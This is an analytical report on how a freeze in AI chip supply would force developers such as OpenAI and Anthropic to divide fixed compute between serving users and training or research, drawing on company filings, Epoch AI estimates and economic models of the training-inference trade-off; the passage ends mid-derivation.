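# Competition between serving users and training frontier models when the stock of AI chips is fixed

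## The question and the terms it needs

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI developers need them both to train a model and to run the finished model each time somebody uses it. A chip cannot do both jobs at once. Competition between the two uses is normally mild, because a developer who wants more of both can rent or buy more chips. If new chips stopped arriving, a larger training run would have to take chips from work already under way.

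A blockade of Taiwan or a bad enough earthquake there could cause such a stop. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI hardware and models, reports that one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC makes them for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so either event would hit all four at once. Chip production also depends on the three firms that make most of the high-bandwidth memory in the chips, and on ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker of the lithography machines that etch the finest features.

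Some supply would continue. TSMC is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and Huawei's Ascend chips, which are made through a separate manufacturing chain, were roughly 6% of chips in 2025. Assuming zero new supply is a simplification that keeps the question clear. The frozen stock is the chips already installed on the day supply ends, and developers must use it both to serve their users and to train their next models.

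### What the chips are doing

Serving, which engineers usually call inference, means running a finished model to answer requests. When a student asks ChatGPT to check an essay, for example, chips in a data centre run for a few seconds to produce the reply. Developers serve paying customers, free users, and their own programmers when they have the model write code.

Research compute is all the computing a developer uses to make models. To learn whether more mathematics in the training data improves a model's reasoning, for example, a team might train a dozen small models on different mixtures and have an older model write practice problems. Only then would it start the final training run, the long job that produces the model the public gets. The preparation can easily use more chips than the final run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research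 compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. A developer short of chips for a final run can therefore take them from its experiments before taking any from serving users. Talk of a choice between "training" and "serving" tends to leave those experiments out.

The opportunity cost of a chip is what it would have earned or achieved in the best use it was taken from. For example, SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres near Memphis, has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If SpaceX had kept those chips to train its own models, it would have paid no rent but given up $920 million a month in income. Reassigning an idle chip has almost no opportunity cost, while the opportunity cost of taking a chip from experiments is whatever they would have taught, which is much harder to price.

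### How big a run the chips can do

Four numbers multiplied together give the size of a training run:

Size of run = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

The answer is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The number of chips includes only those dedicated to this run, and it is the factor that competes directly with serving.

Rated speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip. For Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, it is 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic runs at about half its 8-bit speed, and using the 8-bit rating in the formula for a 16-bit run makes the answer about twice too large. In a freeze nobody can buy faster chips, so using fewer bits is the only way to raise this factor.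 Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a workload achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory, for other chips and occasionally for a technician. A hundred chips at 40% utilisation do as much arithmetic as forty at full utilisation. For training, 40% is a common assumption. A commenter on *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines it with the 16-bit speed to estimate the size of a training run.

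The last factor is time. A six-month run does twice the arithmetic of a three-month run on the same chips, but it also keeps those chips from other work for twice as long, and the model comes out later.

One H100 running at its 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation performs about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 7 million H100-days at that rate. At the 16-bit speed, it would take twice as many. Developers now publish little about their training runs, so larger ones may well exist.

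Fleets mix fast and slow chips, so the number of chips is a misleading measure of computing power. H100-equivalents correct for this by dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The older TPU v5e counts as about a fifth of an H100, based on Epoch AI's sales table.

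Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that the H100-equivalent is based on specifications on paper, and that real performance can differ. The unit is a particularly rough guide to serving, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported an index that takes those into account, and it showed capacity for serving agents (models that carry out long tasks) growing 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic alone. Two chips with the same H100-equivalent rating may therefore differ considerably in their value for serving, so a developer deciding which chips to move from serving to training would want to look at more than the rating.

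### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing, which was $111 billion in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models and uses their prices to estimate how many chips were sold. Other manufacturers disclose less. Most of the intervals in the sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure, and the estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon.

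Chips take time to install after they are sold. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave gave an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to "within weeks" by late in the year, which favours the higher figure. But chip makers may book a sale before the cloud company has the hardware, and heat problems delayed many deployments of Nvidia's GB200 by months in early 2025.

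This gap would matter more in a freeze than it does now. On the day supply ended, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents would still be waiting to be installed. They are not strictly part of the frozen stock, but owners would presumably install them over the following months, raising the working total by a quarter to two-thirds before it levelled off. Wear would reduce the total. Epoch AI does not account for worn-out chips, which is reasonable while they are few compared with new ones, but once the last new chips were installed, wear would be the only thing still changing the total. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though exact lifetimes are disputed.

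The stock has also grown since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total sold grows 2.6-fold over 2026, matching the yearly growth in 8-bit capacity above, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by December. Assuming instead that 2026's additions are 2.5 times 2025's gives a similar total. By these extrapolations, a freeze that began late in 2026 would fix the stock at roughly that size, minus any chips not yet installed. For shares, the end of 2025 is still the better baseline, because Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers refer to that date.

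### Who uses them

Epoch AI's estimates cover five developers: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division of Meta that works on frontier models; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The figures include research, training and serving. The last column shows each median as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running.

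| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the working stock. They come to 51% of the lower figure of 12 million, but that probably doesn't contradict Epoch AI's judgement that the five together likely had less than half. The estimates for Google and Meta already allow for installation time, and a longer delay would shrink them along with the total.

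So most of the world's AI chips were not used to build or run the leading developers' models. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, which includes outside customers as well as business use of Google's own Gemini models. Outside analysts estimated in 2025 that about half of Meta's chips ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. The remaining chips are harder to trace. Their users probably include smaller language-model developers, firms that run models whose weights anyone can download, and groups working on images, biology and robotics. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown.

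AI developers don't always own the chips they use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used. A developer that rents can reallocate only the chips in its contracts, and it may not control all the chips that run its models. For example, Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers on additional hardware that may be a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may lack the operational control to switch such hardware to research. The 1.74 million figure for OpenAI probably excludes those chips. Anthropic's figure includes the chips its cloud partners use to serve its models, which make up roughly a tenth of its total.

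A developer also divides its own fleet between serving users and training models. About half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training, as did more than half of Anthropic's compute spending.

The OpenAI estimate is the best documented of the five, and it shows how many assumptions and adjustments are needed to turn a public disclosure into a chip count. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first adjusts the last figure for rounding and for a one-in-ten chance that it includes cooling and other building loads, which would leave less power for the computers. It then assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, with a short delay. The calculation takes each chip model's known power draw at the server and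 adds 14% for networking and similar equipment. An H100 then needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200 needs about 2,090, but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. A gigawatt of H100s therefore comes to about 690,000 H100-equivalents and a gigawatt of GB200s to about 1.2 million, so the assumed mix strongly affects the result. The median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI's spending provides a check on the power-based estimate. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its estimated rate of spending at the end of that year by the going price of a chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the power-based figure. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, though the ranges overlap.

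The estimates for the other developers are less certain. Anthropic's is based on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. That figure would make Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's size by power, although its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Late growth or cheaper chips could explain the difference. Google's total is fairly well grounded, but DeepMind's share of it could be anything from a third to two-thirds, and Epoch AI admits to significant guesswork. The share used for Meta's estimate is just as uncertain. SpaceXAI is the easiest to estimate because it has published chip counts for its data centres, although Epoch AI's launch post gives a median of 615,000 and its documentation gives 635,000. All five estimates count the chips available to a developer and make no allowance for idle time.

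### A one-off gain and the end of growth

A developer could respond to a freeze by moving chips into its largest training run. This would raise the level of compute in that run, but no amount of reallocation would restore the growth rate lost to the freeze.

A hypothetical developer has a million identical chips and uses 100,000 of them for its largest training run. It can double the run by moving another 100,000 chips to it. A second doubling takes 200,000 more, and a third takes 400,000. The run then uses 800,000 chips, and a fourth doubling would need 1.6 million in total, more than the developer has. Well before the run reached that size, the developer would have almost no chips left for serving customers or running experiments.

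Recent growth has been much faster than a doubling a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable models of all kinds and attributes that growth primarily to larger supercomputers, in other words to the very thing a freeze would stop. If the trend multiplies the largest run by *g* every year, and moving chips multiplies it once by *k*, then the move is worth

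log *k* / log *g* years of the old trend.

At fivefold annual growth, a doubling equals about five months of growth. Going from a tenth of the fleet to all of it, the most the hypothetical developer could do, equals about seventeen months. At the slower rate of 4.1 times a year, the figures are about six and twenty months.

A developer that takes chips from other firms can't sustain its recent growth for long either. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it acquired all 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, its fleet would be about nine times as large, which is a little over a year and a half of growth at that pace. With a fixed stock, any chips one firm gains must also come from another, whereas in 2025 the world total tripled and nearly every firm could expand at the same time.

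Even without a freeze, the largest developers' compute growth may slow. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total only triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than chip production does. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to be a "wall", for three reasons: level spending would still add chips to the stock for years, the chips would keep improving, and companies can do research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. A freeze removes the first two reasons. Companies could still do research and train new models, but their progress would depend on finding better methods, which takes experiments on the same chips that a bigger training run would need.

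## What company accounts show about how chips are divided

The accounts of a few developers record what each company spent on computing and, with some estimation, what the computing was for. They can be used to check the common assumption that most AI chips serve paying users, so that a bigger training run would mainly take chips away from those users.

Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States. A week later it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added results for July to September.

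### Anthropic

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. It reports its costs under three headings, each of which includes some compute. Cost of revenue is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and experiments, plus the compute Anthropic's own staff use. Sales and marketing covers the fees of the cloud companies that resell Claude and, presumably, the chips that serve free users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses these headings to estimate how the compute was divided.

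| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Serving free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Revenue, for comparison | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

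Paying customers used less than half of Anthropic's compute in both periods, and their share fell as the company grew. Anthropic's half-yearly compute bill rose by $6.6 billion. About 71% of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and 21% to serving paying customers.

The figures are limits because the accounting headings mix compute with other costs. The estimate treats the whole cost of revenue as compute, so 27% is an upper limit. The 2025 upper limit for free users counts almost all sales and marketing spending for that period as compute, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts that spending at $120 million. Some of it must have paid for ordinary marketing, so free users probably took less than 5%, and research a little more than 51%.

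Internal use, by contrast, makes the accounts understate serving. When an Anthropic engineer has Claude write code, the chips are running a finished model, but the cost is recorded under research and development. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the $5.93 billion under that heading went to internal use. It would have to be about $1.5 billion, or a quarter, for serving of every kind to reach half of Anthropic's compute. That is possible for a company that relies heavily on its own models, but it would not support the assumption about paying users, because internal use does not come from customers.

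The 27% looks dated after the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. That was more than it had spent in the previous six months, and more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* figure quoted in the newsletter thezvi. About half of the quarter's spending, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors such compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

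Neither Sacra nor *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) divides the third-quarter compute bill between users and research. If research took two-thirds of Anthropic's second-quarter bill of about $5.6 billion, as the first-half split suggests, it used about $3.7 billion. If research had then stayed at that level and all the added compute had gone to users, users would have taken more than 60% of the third-quarter total. Research probably grew as well, so the users' share was probably lower. Still, the first-half split may not hold for the third quarter, because the compute bill nearly doubled in that quarter.

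### OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so estimates of how it divides its chips rely on documents that reached the press. For 2024, Epoch AI used figures that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research. The research figure was amortised, or spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. This brings training and research together to $5 billion, or 74% of the $6.8 billion total.

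The guess about amortisation has a limited effect, since training and research still come to 69% without the doubling. A later report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on serving and hosting at $2.4 billion, which would lower the share to 68%. All these figures rest partly on projections, because the documents predate the final quarter of the year.

By 2025 the balance had shifted towards users. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on serving that year, based on revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported margin of 33% after the cost of serving. OpenAI's cloud bill for the year was reportedly $16.3 billion, so serving would have taken 54% of it. The paper puts serving's share of compute at 40%, which doesn't fit easily with those spending figures. The 40% may predate a March 2026 revision that raised the paper's estimate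 of serving costs. A reasonable estimate is between 40% and 54%.

The total of $16.3 billion has some independent support. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. According to those reports, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The payments to Microsoft probably include a share of OpenAI's revenue as well as cloud fees, so the match is only rough.

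OpenAI spends a much larger share of its cloud bill on free users than Anthropic does. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users and about $4 billion serving free ones. Paying users accounted for about 28% of its cloud bill, close to Anthropic's 27% half a year later. Free users accounted for another quarter, compared with at most 7% at Anthropic.

OpenAI's accounts also leave out the cost of serving its models to Microsoft's cloud customers. According to Epoch AI, before 2026 OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from these sales and did not pay for the chips. Anthropic counts all the revenue from its cloud partners' sales and pays for the chips, so its accounts include the cost of this serving.

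Most of the chips running or developing OpenAI's models may have served users in 2025, once Microsoft's chips are included. If Microsoft's chips amounted to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, as Epoch AI thinks possible, serving took between 52% and 63% of the total. The share that served *paying* users was still only about 42%, even if every Microsoft chip is counted as serving a paying customer. Leaving out Microsoft's chips matters less for 2024. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft's serving costs may have been smaller than OpenAI's own that year, and even if they were equal, serving would have been 42% of the combined total.

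The division varies a lot between companies and from year to year. OpenAI moved towards serving between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic moved towards research between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. In a freeze, each developer would start from a different division, and the chips it could spare would depend partly on how many free users it had. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion of compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so its division may well have changed again.

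### How much of research goes to final runs

How much compute a developer could take from its experiments depends on the share of its research compute that already goes to final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share and compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

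| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The research totals for the Chinese companies come from their listing documents. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs, using the number of operations each released model took to train:

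Cost = operations ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

Speed is in operations per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation on chips rated at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $22 million.

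Neither utilisation nor price is known exactly. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation to range mostly from 15% to 35%, with lower values for reinforcement learning, and the price from $1.50 to $3. The example costs $12 million at the favourable ends of both ranges and $56 million at the unfavourable ends. They drew 50,000 random combinations to see how much this uncertainty affected the shares. They also matched each year's spending to models released one quarter later, because companies pay for training before they release a model.

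MiniMax's 22.6% share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. That is probably too low, since the total still includes any research MiniMax did for those models.

For OpenAI, the most important model was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost from a cluster of between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, for example, using 65,000 chips for 120 days would have cost about $370 million. OpenAI's final training runs for the period cost about $500 million in total. The other $4.5 billion of research compute went to trial runs, generated data, unreleased models and other research.

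OpenAI could therefore have greatly expanded its final training runs without taking chips from users. If it had moved half of that $4.5 billion to final runs in 2024, it would have spent about 5.5 times as much on them, but it would have lost half its experiments. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so the increase would have equaled about a year of growth.

A final training run's share of yearly spending can understate the share of chips it occupies while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates, based on power, that OpenAI had roughly 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. GPT-4.5's cluster would have been between 10% and 26% of that fleet, and a larger share of the smaller fleet OpenAI had when the run began. The run took a small part of the year's spending because it lasted only three to five and a half months. A developer could therefore make its largest run several times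 larger by moving other research chips to it, but not necessarily the ten times larger that a 9.6% yearly share suggests.

Final runs' share of spending also differs from their share of the arithmetic performed. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between runs. Suppose final runs take 10% of spending and reach 35% utilisation, while everything else reaches 15%. The final runs then perform about 21% of the arithmetic. Spending is the more useful measure for a developer deciding where to take chips from, because it tracks chip-hours more closely. The difference in efficiency makes moving chips to the final run slightly more attractive, because each chip does more arithmetic there.

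Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. Such companies can read published research, train on the output of better models, or learn from a competitor's success that an approach works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share does not fit. Three companies with wide error bars are too little evidence to settle the question. The answer matters for a freeze because a developer that could copy its competitors' findings would lose less by cutting its own experiments.

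### Does serving take 60 to 80% of AI compute?

One circulating estimate is that serving users takes 60 to 80% of AI compute. Its origin is uncertain, and it means little without knowing which chips and years it covers, though it could be true for some of them.

It could describe OpenAI in 2025, but only at the bottom of the range, and only if Microsoft's chips are included and the higher estimate of serving costs is right. It doesn't describe OpenAI in 2024. It also doesn't describe Anthropic in the first half of 2025 or 2026, unless Anthropic's internal use was very large.

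The claim that serving takes 60–80% of compute might hold for the world's AI chips as a whole. The five leading developers used only about 38% of the working stock at the end of 2025, so their accounts are weak evidence about the rest. If half of their compute went to serving, everybody else would have had to devote about two-thirds of their chips to serving for it to take 60% of the world total, and about 98% for it to take 80%. Two-thirds is plausible, given how many of those chips are used to select posts and adverts or to run models for cloud customers, but 98% is not, because it would leave almost nothing for training.

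A single developer planning its next model needs to consider only how it divides its own chips. The worldwide figure would be relevant to a government that could draw on every chip in a country.

### What a serving dollar earned

The accounts can also be used to make a first estimate of the revenue lost by taking chips away from customers. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, so each dollar of serving cost brought in about $6.80, up from about $1.10 a year earlier. On average, moving a dollar's worth of chips from customers to a training run would have cost six times as much revenue in 2026 as in 2025.

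Anthropic paid part of that revenue to cloud companies as fees. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, brought in 48% of the revenue. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic records these sales gross, counting the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a cost. Fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025. Subtracting that increase leaves about $5.70 for each dollar spent on serving.

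OpenAI earned far less. Its $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025 comes to about $1.50 for each dollar spent on serving, or about $2.90 counting only the cost of serving paying users. The difference comes from the cost of serving free users, who brought in almost nothing directly.

Anthropic's sixfold rise has several possible causes. Its models became cheaper to run, and its customers may have moved to more profitable products. It also had too few chips to serve everyone, which kept its serving costs down. Anthropic had bought most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so supply did not change when demand surged. Revenue per dollar of total compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This resembles a small-scale freeze, in which each chip earns more because demand grows faster than supply. A long freeze would probably raise the opportunity cost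 of serving chips in the same way, unless demand fell too.

In the third quarter of 2026 the same ratio fell to $1.72. Anthropic blamed the short-term compute for its lower operating margin, and price cuts and discounts had also reduced revenue by about $600 million since the previous quarter. The fall shows a weakness in any ratio that divides by spending on compute. A freeze would make chips scarce whatever they cost, but this kind of ratio changes with their price. If two identical chips earn the same revenue, but Anthropic rents one on an old contract and the other at twice the price, the cheaper chip appears twice as productive.

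Dividing revenue by electrical capacity avoids this problem, though it brings others. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion and 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. In 2024 it had revenue of $3.7 billion and average capacity of about 0.4 gigawatts, or about $9 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $9 billion, according to Sacra. Dividing that by the uncertain 1.4 gigawatts from OpenAI's memo gives about $6.4 billion per gigawatt.

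These figures include the chips that do research. If half of OpenAI's capacity served users, each gigawatt used for serving earned about $21 billion a year, and moving a tenth of a gigawatt to training would have cost about $2.1 billion a year on average. OpenAI's ratio could equally be steady because the company buys chips in proportion to the revenue it expects, so the steadiness does not establish that more chips cause more revenue.

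These averages all overstate what a developer would lose at first, because a developer that has to take chips from users would drop the requests that bring in the least revenue for their cost. Suppose a developer spends $100 on serving and earns $684, the same average as Anthropic. Business customers account for $60 of the cost and $600 of the revenue, subscribers for $30 and $75, and discounted bulk jobs for $10 and $9. Dropping the bulk jobs would free a tenth of its serving chips and lose 90 cents of revenue for each dollar of serving cost moved, compared with the average of $6.84. The developer would lose the full average only if it stopped serving altogether.

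The real distribution is not public, but prices offer some clues. OpenAI used about a quarter of its compute in 2025 to serve free users. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Subscribers on the $20 plan pay the same however much they use it, so a tighter usage limit saves chips and loses no revenue unless they cancel. Anthropic also discounts batch jobs, which do not need an immediate answer. It could delay them for a few days and still collect the money if it had enough chips later.

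The immediate loss does not include later effects. Free users are OpenAI's main form of advertising, and some become subscribers. OpenAI has also begun showing adverts to some free users, which Sevilla and colleagues think could bring in between $2 billion and $15 billion a year. Business customers can be quicker to leave. Sacra notes that many use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them. A customer who reaches a limit at one company may therefore take the next project to the other. This risk would be smaller in a freeze if the other company had no spare chips either.

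### Unmet demand alongside research

Anthropic states in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the same six months, at least 66% of its compute went to training, research and internal use. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which implies that it could have served more customers by doing less research but chose not to.

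A tenth of the compute that Anthropic recorded as research cost about $0.6 billion over the half-year. Suppose it had used that compute to serve customers it was turning away. Even at half the average revenue per dollar of serving compute, it would have gained about $2 billion in revenue, or 12%. Its managers must therefore have expected the research to be worth more than that in the long run, or have had reasons to think the extra revenue was not available.

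The first explanation fits how quickly models lose value. Sevilla and colleagues studied the four months in which GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on serving. That left roughly $2 billion, less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. A developer in that position has to keep doing research to have anything to sell next year, even when current customers are waiting.

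Anthropic also might not have been able to earn the $2 billion. Some of the unmet demand may have come from free users and from subscribers who wanted higher limits, who would have paid little or nothing extra. Some may have come only at busy hours, so chips added to meet it would have sat idle overnight. The filing doesn't include figures for how much demand went unmet or what those customers would have paid. Without them, Anthropic's choice is good evidence that it values research highly, but we can't tell how highly.

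The accounts also can't show which kind of research the company values, because experiments, final runs and internal use all fall under the same heading. They would look the same whether a developer protected its final run and readily gave up some experiments, or did the reverse.

When demand rose further in the third quarter, Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute. It told investors that it expects its use of such compute "to continue to increase in the near term", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The extra compute has let the company postpone part of the choice between customers and research, and postponing it would be much harder in a freeze.

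## What economic models say about the best division

Anthropic kept at least two-thirds of its compute for research, training and internal use while customers waited, and it isn't obvious whether that was too much. Within limits, a developer can spend more chips on training and need fewer to serve its users, or do the reverse, so the answer depends partly on the rate of exchange. Researchers have tried to measure that rate and use it to work out which division needs the least compute in total.

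### How training and serving replace each other

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two approximations give its compute costs in operations:

Training = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Serving = 2 × parameters × tokens served

Training on a token takes three times as much computation as serving one because the computer must also work backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change.

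Training and serving both take more compute as the number of parameters rises, so a smaller model takes less compute to serve. It can match a larger model if it trains on more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training compute gives the best results at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. Engineers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained with it, and they call training on more tokens per parameter overtraining. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model had 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter (*Foundations of the Scaling Law*, 2026).

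A developer can also use less computing power for training and more for serving by giving a weaker model more attempts at each problem. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, ten independent attempts will include a correct answer about 65% of the time. Something must then pick out the correct answer, which is easy for code that can be checked with tests but hard for legal advice. Letting the model reason for longer before it answers has a similar effect.

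*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gave the first broad measurements of this trade-off. Overtraining could cut the compute for each request by 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) but required 1.2 orders (about sixteenfold) more training compute. Repeated attempts at programming problems could save one order of training compute for 1.45 orders more serving compute. If checking answers took little compute, repeated attempts could save three orders of training compute for six more of serving, but that figure extrapolates far beyond the data. As a rule of thumb, each technique saved about one order of magnitude in either training or serving and added somewhat more than one to the other. Combining techniques could save two or three orders.

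Villalobos and Atkinson could not put a figure on chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. It has since become the most important of these techniques, because OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models depend on it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models did as well on three science and mathematics tests as ordinary models would have with around ten times more pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text.

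Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and reinforces the attempts that succeed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared this training with longer reasoning, using charts OpenAI published. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more reasoning raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. Ord also estimates, partly from the 2023 work, that 100 times more pre-training improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more compute at serving.

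The figure for reinforcement learning is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that it comes from a few points on charts that lack absolute numbers, and that methods have probably improved since. In small-scale tests, one newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as an older one. If the gain also doubled at the frontier, reinforcement learning would be as good a use of compute as longer reasoning.

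### Erdil's rule

Ege Erdil turned these exchange rates into a rule for dividing compute in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. If raising training compute by β orders of magnitude lets a developer cut serving compute by α orders without making the answers worse, total compute is lowest when training gets α/(α + β) of it and serving gets β/(α + β).

The proof is short. A developer uses T for training and I for serving. Moving along the exchange by an amount *t* changes the total to

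C(*t*) = T × 10^(β*t*) + I × 10^(−α*t*)

while quality stays the same. If T and I are already the cheapest pair, a small move in either direction can't lower the total, so the slope of C must be zero at *t* = 0. The slope there is ln 10 × (βT − αI), which gives

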